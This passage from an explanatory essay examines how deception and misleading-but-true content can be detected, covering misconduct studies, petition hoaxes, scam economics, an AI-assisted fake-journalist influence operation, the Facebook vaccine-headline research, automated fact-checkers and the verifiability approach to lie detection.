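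Deceptive authors also make true claims, so finding a false credential raises the probability that a health claim is false by less than it raises the probability that the author is deceptive. Suppose 80% of the health claims from deceptive accounts are false, and 30% of those from other accounts. Before any check, a random account's claim has a 32.5% chance of being false. That chance rises to about 56% if a perfect check finds a false credential, and to about 44% if the error-prone check flags one. A flag is therefore a good reason to look into the health claim, but not to declare it false.

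### Whether one deception predicts others

The likelihood ratio in the example is invented. To measure a real one, researchers would first have to determine which accounts are deceptive without using the credential check, which is the hardest step. There is better evidence on the broader question of whether people who deceive or break rules once are more likely to do so again.

In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, Henle, Dineen and Duffy developed a questionnaire for job seekers on three kinds of résumé fraud: inventing facts, embellishing them and leaving out damaging ones. People who admitted to more résumé fraud also performed worse at work and broke more workplace rules, even after controlling for deception in interviews. This is close to inferring later conduct from a false credential. However, the measure relies on what people admit, and those who are frank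 about one kind of misconduct may also be frank about others. A lookup would also miss most of the embellishments and omissions that the questionnaire counts.

Official records avoid that problem. Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), used regulators' public records on every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Their definition of misconduct included settled customer complaints, final rulings by regulators and dismissals after allegations. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

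Even so, an adviser with a record had only about a 3% chance of new misconduct in a given year, five times the rate of about 0.6% for all advisers. In Bayes' rule, an earlier record has a likelihood ratio of about 5. If a false credential were no more informative than that, finding one would raise the probability of deception in the example from 5% to about 21%, not 51%. The records also include settlements that a firm may have paid to avoid a lawsuit, and regulators may watch past offenders more closely.

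Those advisers repeated misconduct within one profession, whereas readers are supposed to use a false licence to judge a cure. In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (2019), Griffin, Kruger and Maturana looked for a connection between people's conduct in different areas of life. They matched leaked customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, with records of professional misconduct. Police officers and financial advisers who had used the site were significantly more likely to have such a record. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used it were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. This suggests that dishonesty in one area carries over to others to some extent, though people who take one kind of risk may simply take others as well.

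False stories online also come disproportionately from a few repeat spreaders. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. Just 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) tested whether past behaviour predicted later behaviour by ranking accounts on two months of data and following them for eight more. Ten accounts were the original source of more than a third of the material from low-credibility sites in those eight months.

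These studies rated websites rather than individual posts, so some of the stories they counted were true. The most active spreaders also post a lot in general. Above all, many of them may believe what they share. The results are a good reason to check an account's next post after a false one, but they don't show that the account's owner is lying.

### Joke names on petitions

A 1998 US petition urged the government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. It soon had more than 15,000 signatures, supposedly from scientists, including "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of a member of the Spice Girls. The organiser, Arthur Robinson, conceded that the name was fake and said there was no way to filter such names out of thousands of signatures. Critics also questioned the name Perry S. Mason, because Perry Mason is a fictional lawyer, but the signatory was a real chemist.

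In November 2019, more than 11,000 people signed a statement by scientists declaring a climate emergency. The names on the list included Mickey Mouse and Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books. The organisers removed a few dozen invalid names, well under 1% of the total.

One false signature doesn't discredit a whole petition. If it did, these two would discredit both sides of the same dispute. The people who wrote the false names didn't write the petitions. Almost any list that strangers can join will attract jokers, whether or not its claims are sound, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Opponents can also plant a false name to expose it, which works better when more readers believe that one false name discredits the petition.

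Joke names on the petitions show that the organisers hadn't verified every signature. That is a reason to doubt the number of scientists who signed, but not the petitions' claims about the climate.

A random sample is a much better way to judge the scientific support behind such a list than a name picked out because it looks funny, like the Spice Girl's. *Scientific American* picked 30 names at random from the 1,400 signatories of the 1998 petition who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven said they still agreed with the petition, and only one of these was an active climate researcher. Six said they wouldn't sign it now, three didn't remember it, one had died and five didn't answer.

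### Scams that most people see through

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that an obvious falsehood can be deliberate, though it usually looks like carelessness or incompetence. The scam emails promise a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment. About half of those in one online collection mentioned Nigeria, although the story is so notorious that most people recognise it at once.

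Herley's explanation is that sending emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time. Someone who writes back and then becomes suspicious wastes that time. An implausible story puts such people off at the start, so most of those who reply are likely to pay. In simplified form, the scammer's profit is

profit = v × G − n × C

where v is the number of people who reply and eventually pay, G is the gain from each, n is the number who reply but never pay, and C is the cost of dealing with each of them.

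Suppose a scammer makes $2,000 from each person who pays and spends $20 on each conversation with someone who doesn't. A plausible email attracts 60 people who pay and 10,000 who don't, so the scammer loses $80,000. An absurd email attracts only 30 people who pay, but it also attracts only 200 who don't, so the scammer makes $56,000.

If Herley is right, a crude falsehood is still strong evidence of deception, but not of carelessness. Exposing it may also do little harm to the scam, because the people most likely to look it up were never going to pay.

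Herley modeled what would be profitable but didn't test whether scammers think this way. They may just copy emails that have worked before. The calculation also depends on the cost of a reply, which chatbots can reduce. If a wasted conversation cost $1, the plausible email would make $110,000 and the absurd one $59,800. Cheap automated replies would give scammers a reason to write emails that more people believe.

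### Seven journalists who didn't exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an operation its investigators called "Bogus Bylines". People apparently based in Iran invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to help place articles under the invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran, or international politics more broadly.

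An editor who looked up one of the names would probably have found nothing wrong. Mina (2026) points out in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a search might have turned up earlier articles, a biography and several matching social media profiles. "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The operators had ChatGPT write the professional biography of another invented author, "Michael Harrison". Even if a search had found nothing, that would not have proved a name was fake, because the United States has no register of freelance journalists.

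Each published article also made the next check easier to pass. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* traced work by "Ericka Feusier" to *Eurasia Review*, *Common Dreams* and the *IA Forum*. Each outlet may have relied on the others, even though together they look like three independent confirmations that the writer exists. The fake experts in the British press, by contrast, often had no social media profiles.

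A more thorough check might have raised suspicion. The account information that the platforms display indicated that Hoskins's accounts were active from Iran, which fits badly with the biography. This isn't proof, since an American writer can work abroad and a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) can make an account appear to be in the wrong country.

The name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). An editor who checked new contributors' names against earlier investigations could have found the match. But the name is common enough to belong to many real people, and the check would have exposed only one of the seven. A video call would have been a better test, because the operators would have needed someone to play the American writer.

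Some outlets made no such check. The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, received a Hoskins column through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and trusted PeaceVoice, so he didn't verify the author's identity. Anyone can post on the community pages of the political site Daily Kos without prior review. The rules there forbid pretending to be someone else, but the Hoskins posts were still up when NPR published *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

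OpenAI exposed the operation because it could see how the operators used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the accounts appeared to originate in Iran, used mainly Persian prompts and connected through VPNs. The operators asked ChatGPT to compare drafts with an outlet's submission guidelines, revise them and write the covering email to the editor. They also used it for internal reports on their work. OpenAI could link the seven names to one operation from this activity, which an editor with a single suspicious byline could not have done.

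The method works only when the operators use a company's service. OpenAI would have seen none of this if they had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Closing the accounts also didn't end publication at once. According to Iran Journal, all of them were blocked by August 2026, but the latest article appeared in October. It may have been a reprint or an old submission, or the operators may have found another tool.

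In other operations, the texts themselves contained something that a search could catch. OpenAI compared the seven authors to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a 2017 Russian campaign. When the magazine *CounterPunch* learned that the FBI suspected her, its editors went back through her articles and found plagiarism. In 2026 OpenAI examined the website of the International Burke Institute, which was linked to a Russian campaign and claimed to have experts such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. Of 36 sampled articles, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and some carried the wrong author's name. A lazy contributor could explain one copied article, but 34 out of 36 show that the site got its content by copying.

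OpenAI couldn't establish who was behind the seven journalists. NPR reports that OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial business running influence campaigns for clients. The Jerusalem Post attributes the operation to Iran itself, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence, because accounts in Iran could belong to a contractor and OpenAI doesn't name the client.

The operators seem to have misled the people they reported to as well. Besides placing articles, they posted social media comments, which attracted little attention. Their internal reports measured success by views of the posts under which the comments appeared, not views of the comments themselves, a method OpenAI called misleading. On OpenAI's six-point scale of impact, the comments rated only 2 and the articles 4. One outlet that carried the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, though OpenAI's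 figures don't show how many of them read any of the articles.

PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after the discovery. Those rules address how the operators polished the columns, but a person could have written every word under the same false name. The false name is a good reason to reject anything in the articles that rests on the author's word, such as a claim to have witnessed an event. It is a weaker reason to reject the arguments, which readers can assess without knowing who made them. As Mina notes, an article could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who commissioned it.

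## Misleading people without a false statement

A text can mislead people even if its author is real and every sentence is true. The cardiologist's post about the vaccine trial leaves out the deaths in the placebo group, which leads readers to conclude that the vaccine kills people. The post never says this, so a program that checks its claims finds nothing false.

Some definitions of disinformation leave such posts out. In 2011 the philosopher Luciano Floridi defined it as false content that someone conveys to mislead. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, objects that this is too narrow, because people can use true statements to mislead just as deliberately and with similar harm. For example, when pursuers who didn't recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he answered, "Not far away." A television commercial for the insecticide Black Flag showed a real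 test against a competing brand, but the cockroaches had been bred to resist the competitor's poison.

Fallis instead defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. It usually has that function because someone intends it to, but Fallis also counts cases where the source regularly benefits from people being misled, such as a website that gains readers from conspiracy theories its owner believes. This is wider than the usual definition, which requires intent. A statement can also become disinformation after publication. If the cardiologist sees from the replies that readers blame the vaccine and still doesn't mention the placebo group, the readers' mistake is no longer an accident.

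### Lying, misleading and paltering

Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, contrasts lying with misleading. Someone who falsely claims to be an expert on statistics in order to deceive is lying. The same person could mislead by truthfully saying, "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel", and letting the audience conclude that they are an expert. A better-known example, from Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." The present tense made the sentence true if the affair was over by then.

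Saul argues, in Webber's (2023) summary, that lying is no worse than misleading someone without a false statement, though many people think it is. The two need not differ in intention, in outcome or even much in the means. One reply is that a person who misleads but never lies is still a usable source, since listeners can rely on the literal words and ignore the hints. But listeners can do this only if they know that the speaker misleads but never lies. If Saul is right, a platform that acts only against false statements treats equally bad conduct differently. It may still have a practical reason to do so, since proving that a statement is false is far easier than proving that it misleads.

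In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied the active use of true statements to mislead, which they call paltering. A seller who knows a car's brakes are faulty palters by saying, truthfully, "I drove it to the coast last week without any trouble." Saying the brakes are fine would be a lie, and keeping quiet about them would be an omission.

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The research had more than 1,750 participants, according to Time. Of the experienced negotiators on a Harvard executive course, 52% admitted to paltering, the NZ Herald reported. Participants thought it more ethical than lying, and the researchers found that it can help negotiators get a better deal. This suggests that people who would hesitate to lie may palter readily, though a negotiation differs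 from a public post that thousands of strangers can answer.

These findings also need some caution because Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paltering paper's five authors, in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* documents where the data for each study in the paltering paper came from.

### Four ways to mislead with true statements

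The simplest way to mislead without a false statement is to omit a fact about the event itself. Before the 2020 US election, the most popular story on Facebook was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was true, but there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump, and this was missing from the headline. The example comes from Jennifer Allen, a researcher quoted in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

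A statistic can mislead when the author leaves out the figure to compare it with. In November 2022 the Washington Post ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", which it later changed. Suppose 800,000 people in a population of one million are vaccinated, and the disease kills 4 in 100,000 vaccinated people and 10 in 100,000 unvaccinated people. It then kills 32 vaccinated people and 20 unvaccinated people, so the vaccinated account for about 62% of the deaths even though the vaccine cuts the risk of dying by 60%.

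In a suggestive sequence, the writer reports two events in order and lets readers infer that the first caused the second. "She took the vaccine on Monday and died on Friday" may be true even if she died of an undiagnosed heart condition. If one healthy person in 100,000 dies in any two-week period, then among ten million healthy people who get a harmless injection, about 100 will die within two weeks of it, and each death could produce an accurate and alarming headline.

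Old material can mislead when people share it as if it described the present. For example, someone might post a genuine photograph of a flooded street, without a date, during a new storm. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler case, in which Twitter users opposed to COVID-19 vaccines shared a 2017 article by the broadcaster NPR headlined "Mutant Strains Of Polio Vaccine Now Cause More Paralysis Than Wild Polio". The article was about a vaccine that contains a weakened live virus, unlike the American COVID-19 vaccines.

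Authors can combine these methods. The cardiologist's post puts the deaths after the injections and leaves out the comparison with the placebo group, the only one that would show whether this order is evidence that the injections caused the deaths.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much different kinds of Facebook content discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that content has a large effect only if it persuades people and many people see it. In simplified form, the effect of a link on the average user is

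effect = change in intention per view × views per user

and the total effect is the sum over all links.

*Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study that showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Headlines with false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points. But the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health, whether or not the headline was true.

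Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used ratings of this kind, together with language-processing software, to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that many people saw on Facebook from January to March 2021. Facebook's own data supplied the number of viewers. CIDRAP's *Study* gives the main results, for about 233 million US users:

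| | Flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation | Unflagged but vaccine-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Persuasive effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in the average user's intention | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged content had about 46 times the effect of the flagged links, almost entirely because more people saw it. The flagged links received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 per user. At 1.5 points per view, a rough calculation puts the drop in average intention at about 0.06 points, close to the published estimate.

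The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that a federal health agency was investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Even if each view was only a third as persuasive as a view of a flagged link, the article would have had about twice the combined effect of the flagged links.

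The article itself said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably didn't read that far. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts, which found that people had shared 75% of news links without opening them first.

### What the estimate assumes

Survey participants read a headline because the survey put it in front of them, while Facebook users may scroll past it, so a view on Facebook is probably less persuasive than the experiments suggest. The estimates for flagged and unflagged content would then both be too high, but their ratio might be much the same. Adding up the effects of many links also assumes that a user's tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. If later headlines have less effect, the estimate for unflagged content falls more than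 the one for flagged content, because people saw much more of it.

The data cover only links, so they leave out claims in photos, videos and plain text. Including these could lower the ratio, since outright falsehoods may be more common in memes than in news links.

The unflagged group may also include false stories, because fact-checkers can't examine every link. CIDRAP calls the unflagged posts truthful, but the comparison doesn't show that they are. Facebook also showed posts to fewer people once its fact-checkers had rated them false, so the small audience for flagged links may partly be a success of fact-checking.

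The study also does not show that everyone who became less willing to get vaccinated had been misled, since an accurate and complete report of a real side effect can also make people less willing. But even if only a tenth of the unflagged links' effect came from true but misleading stories, that tenth would still be more than four times the effect of the flagged links.

The evidence for an effect on behaviour is weaker than the evidence for an effect on intentions. A 2.28-point drop in intentions among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people, and the researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without this content. Allen calls that figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

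### Accurate articles shared alongside fake news

Goel and colleagues looked at what else the people who share fake news pass on. They collected news links that a panel of US voters had shared on Twitter between May 2018 and November 2021. For each mainstream article, they calculated how often the same users also shared stories from sites that regularly publish false content, adjusting for the popularity of both. They then compared articles that scored in the top 1% with articles from the same outlets that scored outside the top 5%.

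Software then reduced the texts to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". It took the statements from fake news and from about 24,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and searched for them in the mainstream articles. The high-scoring articles contained 0.94 of these statements on average, compared with 0.58 in the others. Some overlap is unavoidable with a list of more than 27,000 statements, but the difference remained when Goel and colleagues accounted for the political leanings of each article's audience. The high-scoring articles also had more sharers than fake news, about 121 each compared with 58.

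A shared phrase doesn't make an article misleading, and the main analysis didn't examine what users wrote when they shared an article. The case studies are more informative. Of nine vaccine articles from liberal outlets that the researchers examined closely, three had headlines that were easy to misuse, two were old stories in a new context, and four had no obvious misleading use.

In the second case study, on voter fraud, people used individual true cases to support a much larger claim. One user shared a report about a West Virginia mail carrier who had pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, mocking the idea that this "would never really happen". The report refutes the claim that fraud never happens, but it doesn't show that fraud is common enough to decide a presidential election, which was the claim in dispute.

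Many users may have shared mainstream articles only to criticise them. To test this, three people read 100 random tweets in which frequent sharers of fake news linked to a trustworthy source. Only three tweets struck most of the readers as critical of the article. The results fit the idea that people use accurate articles to support a larger claim, but they don't show whether the users meant to mislead or believed that claim themselves.

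### What a checker of context would need

A system such as SkillCheck starts by splitting a text into claims. It would extract "eleven people died in the trial after receiving the vaccine" from the cardiologist's post, find the trial report and correctly return "supported". A system that reads the whole post at once wouldn't flag it either if its instructions limit it to reporting factual errors.

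To catch the post, a checker would first have to write down the implied conclusion, in this case that the vaccine raises the risk of death. People draw such conclusions partly because they expect a speaker to mention everything relevant. Someone who answers "Amy and Bonnie" when asked who came to a party suggests that nobody else came. Goel and colleagues use this example to explain how readers could misunderstand a headline in The Hill, "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". The headline doesn't mention unvaccinated people, so readers may conclude that unvaccinated people spread the virus less.

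The checker would then have to find the missing comparison. The cardiologist's post omits the twelve deaths in the equally large placebo group, and the Washington Post headline omits the share of the population that had been vaccinated. Neither text provides search terms for the missing figure, so the checker would have to identify what kind of evidence the implied conclusion needs.

It would also need a standard of relevance, because every text leaves out almost everything. The cardiologist doesn't mention the participants' average age or the city where the trial took place. One workable test is whether learning the missing fact would make a reader give up the conclusion. Under this test, the placebo deaths are relevant but the city isn't. The answer still depends on the reader, since a statistician would immediately ask about the placebo group. Fallis suggests judging by what would mislead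 a reasonable person, a standard that American regulators use for deceptive advertising.

Old articles are the exception, because a program can detect them by comparing dates. In 2020 Facebook began warning users before they shared an article more than 90 days old. The warning doesn't show whether the article's age matters, and it doesn't help when the sharer already gives the date. One Twitter user introduced a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots with the word "FLASHBACK" and the year, and used it to support claims about the 2020 election.

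### How well current systems detect missing context

The tests of SkillCheck give some indirect evidence. One of its instruction files covers cherry-picking, misleading framing and how to tell misleading claims from merely incomplete ones. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often the system correctly identified claims with cherry-picked or conflicting evidence.

SkillCheck's macro F1 of about 0.5 suggests it scored poorly on at least one of the less common verdicts. If it scored 0.8 on both "supported" and "refuted", its average on the other two verdicts would be about 0.2. The actual scores may differ, and the poor results could come mainly from "not enough information".

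In the smaller open-web test, where "misleading" was one of four possible verdicts, the models' accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 62.9%. The best models of late 2026 probably do better.

Even a correct verdict wouldn't show that a system had found the missing fact, because the label in the main test combines cherry-picking with conflicting evidence. An error by DEFAME, the version without AFP's guidelines, shows how the two can be confused. The system was checking the false claim that Donald Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. It found an order that encouraged vaccination and a mandate for members of the armed forces, treated them as contradictory although they were about different people, and chose the combined label.

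The tests also use claims that fact-checkers had already chosen to examine, so they can't measure how often a system would flag an ordinary, fair article for leaving something out. That rate would matter a great deal to a platform that checked millions of posts.

### Whether judging implications is a matter of opinion

Critics can object that checking what a text implies means judging claims its author never made. One reader might take the report on the West Virginia mail carrier to imply that election fraud happens, which is true, while another might take it to imply that fraud decides elections. A checker who assumes the second reading can "refute" an accurate report. People who distrust vaccines and people who promote them will also disagree about which facts a story needs, and checkers could demand context mainly from the side they dislike.

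An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could show the cardiologist's post to two random groups, add the placebo deaths for one of them, and ask both whether the vaccine raises the risk of death. If the answers differ sharply, the omission affects what readers conclude. Allen and colleagues' survey shows that such tests are possible for headlines, but running one for every post would be slow and expensive. Someone would also have to decide which fact to add.

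A more limited checker could give no verdict and only add a sentence such as "The trial also recorded twelve deaths in the placebo group, which was the same size." Anyone can verify that sentence. Choosing to attach it to this post still involves judgement, but readers can see what the checker added and draw their own conclusions.

True stories from reputable newspapers are harder for platforms to handle. Allen, Watts and Rand say there is no straightforward way to weigh free expression against the harm these stories can do. Allen suggests letting users add context, as Community Notes does, and Rand wants editors to ask whether a headline is likely to create a false impression as well as whether it is false. Neither proposal requires platforms to remove accurate articles.

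### Ease of checking and importance

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes choosing which claims to check by the harm they could do. Checkers may be drawn instead to claims that a lookup can settle, because those take little effort. The proposed model grew out of a study of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, which compared those that had contributed to real harm with similar ones that hadn't. It counts only harm that others can verify, such as illness, violence, bad policy or damage to a business, so a false belief alone doesn't count.

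A fact-checker who uses the model asks whether the claim would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause harm, and whether those people have the means and the motive to act on it. A true statement can meet the first condition if someone has distorted it or taken it out of context. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a Washington restaurant, but only one of them was needed to attack the restaurant. A boycott needs thousands of people to hurt a large company. Some false claims can do harm even if nobody believes them, such as those used to get people to click a link that spreads a computer virus.

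The first example below is from Cunliffe-Jones, and the others apply the model to claims from earlier sections.

| Claim | Difficulty of checking | Potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| A news report names the wrong type of plane in a crash | Easy | None, if the rest of the report is right |
| The herbal-drink seller's licence number | Easy | Serious, if diabetics give up their medicine for the drink |
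| "Leading expert" in a gardener's profile | Impossible to look up | Very little |
| The cardiologist's eleven deaths | Easy to confirm, hard to put in context | Serious, if many readers refuse the vaccine |

A program that handled the easiest of these problems first would correct the detail about the plane before it got to the missing placebo group, and it might never reach the placebo group.

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024, and an evaluation of that year's trial found that it helped them focus on urgent claims. It is less clear how well the model predicts harm. Cunliffe-Jones, who developed it, says that the judgements are complex and that it is hard to get different people to make them consistently. A next step is for independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with what happened.

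## How careful deceivers pass a lookup

The cardiologist's post passes a check because everything in it is true. People who need others to believe something false can prepare for a check by leaving out details that could be tested, borrowing a real person's record, or arranging for a supporting source to exist.

### Leaving out checkable details

If the man with the herbal drink had written "years of clinical experience" instead of his licence number, the program would have had nothing to look up. Psychologists have tried to use this kind of avoidance to detect lying. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced the verifiability approach in 2014. Liars have a reason to include details, because a detailed story sounds more truthful than a vague one, but any detail that someone could check might expose the lie. The approach therefore predicts that liars will give fewer checkable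 details than truth tellers.

*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker in a park who sees a rabbit run past and drops a last cigarette on the wet grass. The story is vivid, but no witness or record could confirm it.

To score a statement, researchers first count the details about what the person giving it saw, heard or did, and where and when. They then mark a detail as verifiable if an identifiable person took part in the activity or witnessed it, or if a document, payment or camera might have recorded it. One pilot statement described buying a sandwich on campus. The waiting time that the person at the counter had mentioned counted as verifiable, because an investigator could use the time and place to find that person. The researchers judge only whether someone could check a detail, and don't check it themselves.

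Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, appeared in March 2021. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details, with an effect size of g = 0.42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found d = 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. Both measures express the gap between the groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

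d = (truth tellers' average − liars' average) / standard deviation

The measure g corrects slightly for small samples. The two results are close, but the meta-analyses probably drew on many of the same studies, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

The effect varies with the setting. Palena and colleagues found that it depended on whether researchers had warned participants that they would look for checkable details, and on whether the statement described an event. In the other meta-analysis, the effect was much larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. The method may therefore work less well online, where deceivers usually have such an incentive.

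Neither meta-analysis found that liars give more *un*verifiable details. Liars apparently don't fill the gap with rabbits and wet grass. They just say less.

### An independent replication

Verschuere and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with 72 people at the University of Amsterdam, after registering their predictions. The liars stole a statistics exam from a department's mailbox and copied it, while the truth tellers spent 15 minutes on ordinary activities around the campus. The researchers warned both groups that the interviewer would check whether their details could be verified. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done only ordinary things.

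| | Truth tellers | Liars | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable details, 2014 experiment | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Verifiable details, replication | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| All details, replication | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

The prediction held in the replication, but the effect was less than half the original size, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.98. An earlier review had found 13 published reports on the approach, each co-authored by at least one of its three inventors, so the replication may be the first fully independent test.

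Counting every detail separated the groups better than counting only the verifiable ones. This was also true of the original data, where counting every detail gave an effect of 1.56. The verifiability approach may therefore add nothing to the simpler observation that liars give less detail of any kind.

Only 46% of the participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details, so the study provides little evidence about liars who expect a check, the group that matters here. Among the 33 participants who did expect one, the effect was 0.64, but the group was too small to rule out an effect of zero.

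### How far liars and truth tellers overlap

At d = 0.5, the scores of liars and truth tellers overlap by about 80%. In about 64% of random pairs of one truth teller and one liar, the truth teller will have given more verifiable details, compared with 50% by chance. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 60% of people correctly.

These figures assume that both groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, but the real scores were less regular. One truth teller gave 43 verifiable details when the average was seven. Even if the assumption held, a score below the cut-off would be weak evidence of deception. In the earlier example where 5% of accounts are deceptive, it would raise the probability of deception only to about 7%.

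The sign is probably weaker still in online text. The experiments asked people to account for a particular 15 or 30 minutes, so a missing witness or receipt was easy to notice. Someone posting about a herbal drink chooses what to write about and how much to say. Honest people also leave out checkable details online, often to protect their privacy or keep a post short. Palena and colleagues found that the share of verifiable details separated the groups better in some media than in others, another reason not to assume that interview results hold for posts.

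Online deceivers can also mix lies into a story that is mostly true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested this by having participants write a true account of an event from their own lives, then rewrite it with some lies added. About two thirds of a typical altered account was still true. A language model trained for the task told the true accounts from the altered ones with 64% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Someone who lies this way can include many checkable details, as long as those details come from the true part of the story.

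A missing licence number therefore hardly justifies flagging the account, but it is a reason to ask for the number. Declining to give it when asked is more informative than leaving it out, because the person has then chosen to withhold it.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have a stronger argument for suspecting people who don't offer proof. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove how good their product is, and can't fake the proof, buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of low quality.

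Suppose three equally common types of people give health advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, specialists deserve a trust score of 90, people with a little training deserve 45, and people with no training deserve 15. All of them want as much trust as they can get. Each can either show a certificate that nobody can forge or say nothing about their qualifications. Readers give each person who says nothing the average score that the silent group deserves.

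| Who stays silent | Trust for silent people | Who does better by showing a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 50 | The specialist, who gets 90 |
| The partly trained and the untrained | 30 | The partly trained person, who gets 45 |
| Only the untrained | 15 | Nobody |

At first, the partly trained person prefers to stay silent, because the silent group's average of 50 is higher than their own 45. But once the specialists have left the silent group, its average falls to 30, and the partly trained person has to speak up too. Only the untrained are left, so readers know that anyone who is silent is untrained. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked online, a deceiver would gain nothing by leaving out the licence number.

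It fails when readers don't notice that someone hasn't mentioned a qualification. Suppose they give anyone who doesn't mention one a score of 50, without asking why. Specialists still show their certificates, but partly trained people now prefer to stay silent, and an untrained person gets 50 instead of 15.

Silence still benefits untrained people when fewer readers are inattentive. Suppose half the readers give silent people 50 and the other half reason correctly. A partly trained person could expect at most 40 on average from silence (half of 50 plus half of 30), and so shows the certificate. An untrained person then gets 50 from the inattentive half and 15 from the other half, an average of 32.5. That is more than twice what the person deserves, and all of the excess comes from the inattentive readers.

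Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in an experiment where one player had private information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. On average, the informed players accurately predicted how the others would react, and they withheld bad news because they correctly expected to benefit.

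The receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of online posts are in a similar position because they seldom find out what qualifications a silent author had. An article on the economics site VoxEU about voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

Even perfectly attentive readers can't reliably treat silence as a sign of deception if honest people are often silent too. *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication* (Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, 2017) cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that unravelling breaks down when the audience can't tell whether a silent person has any information to reveal. Many doctors, for example, never mention their licence online because it doesn't occur to them.

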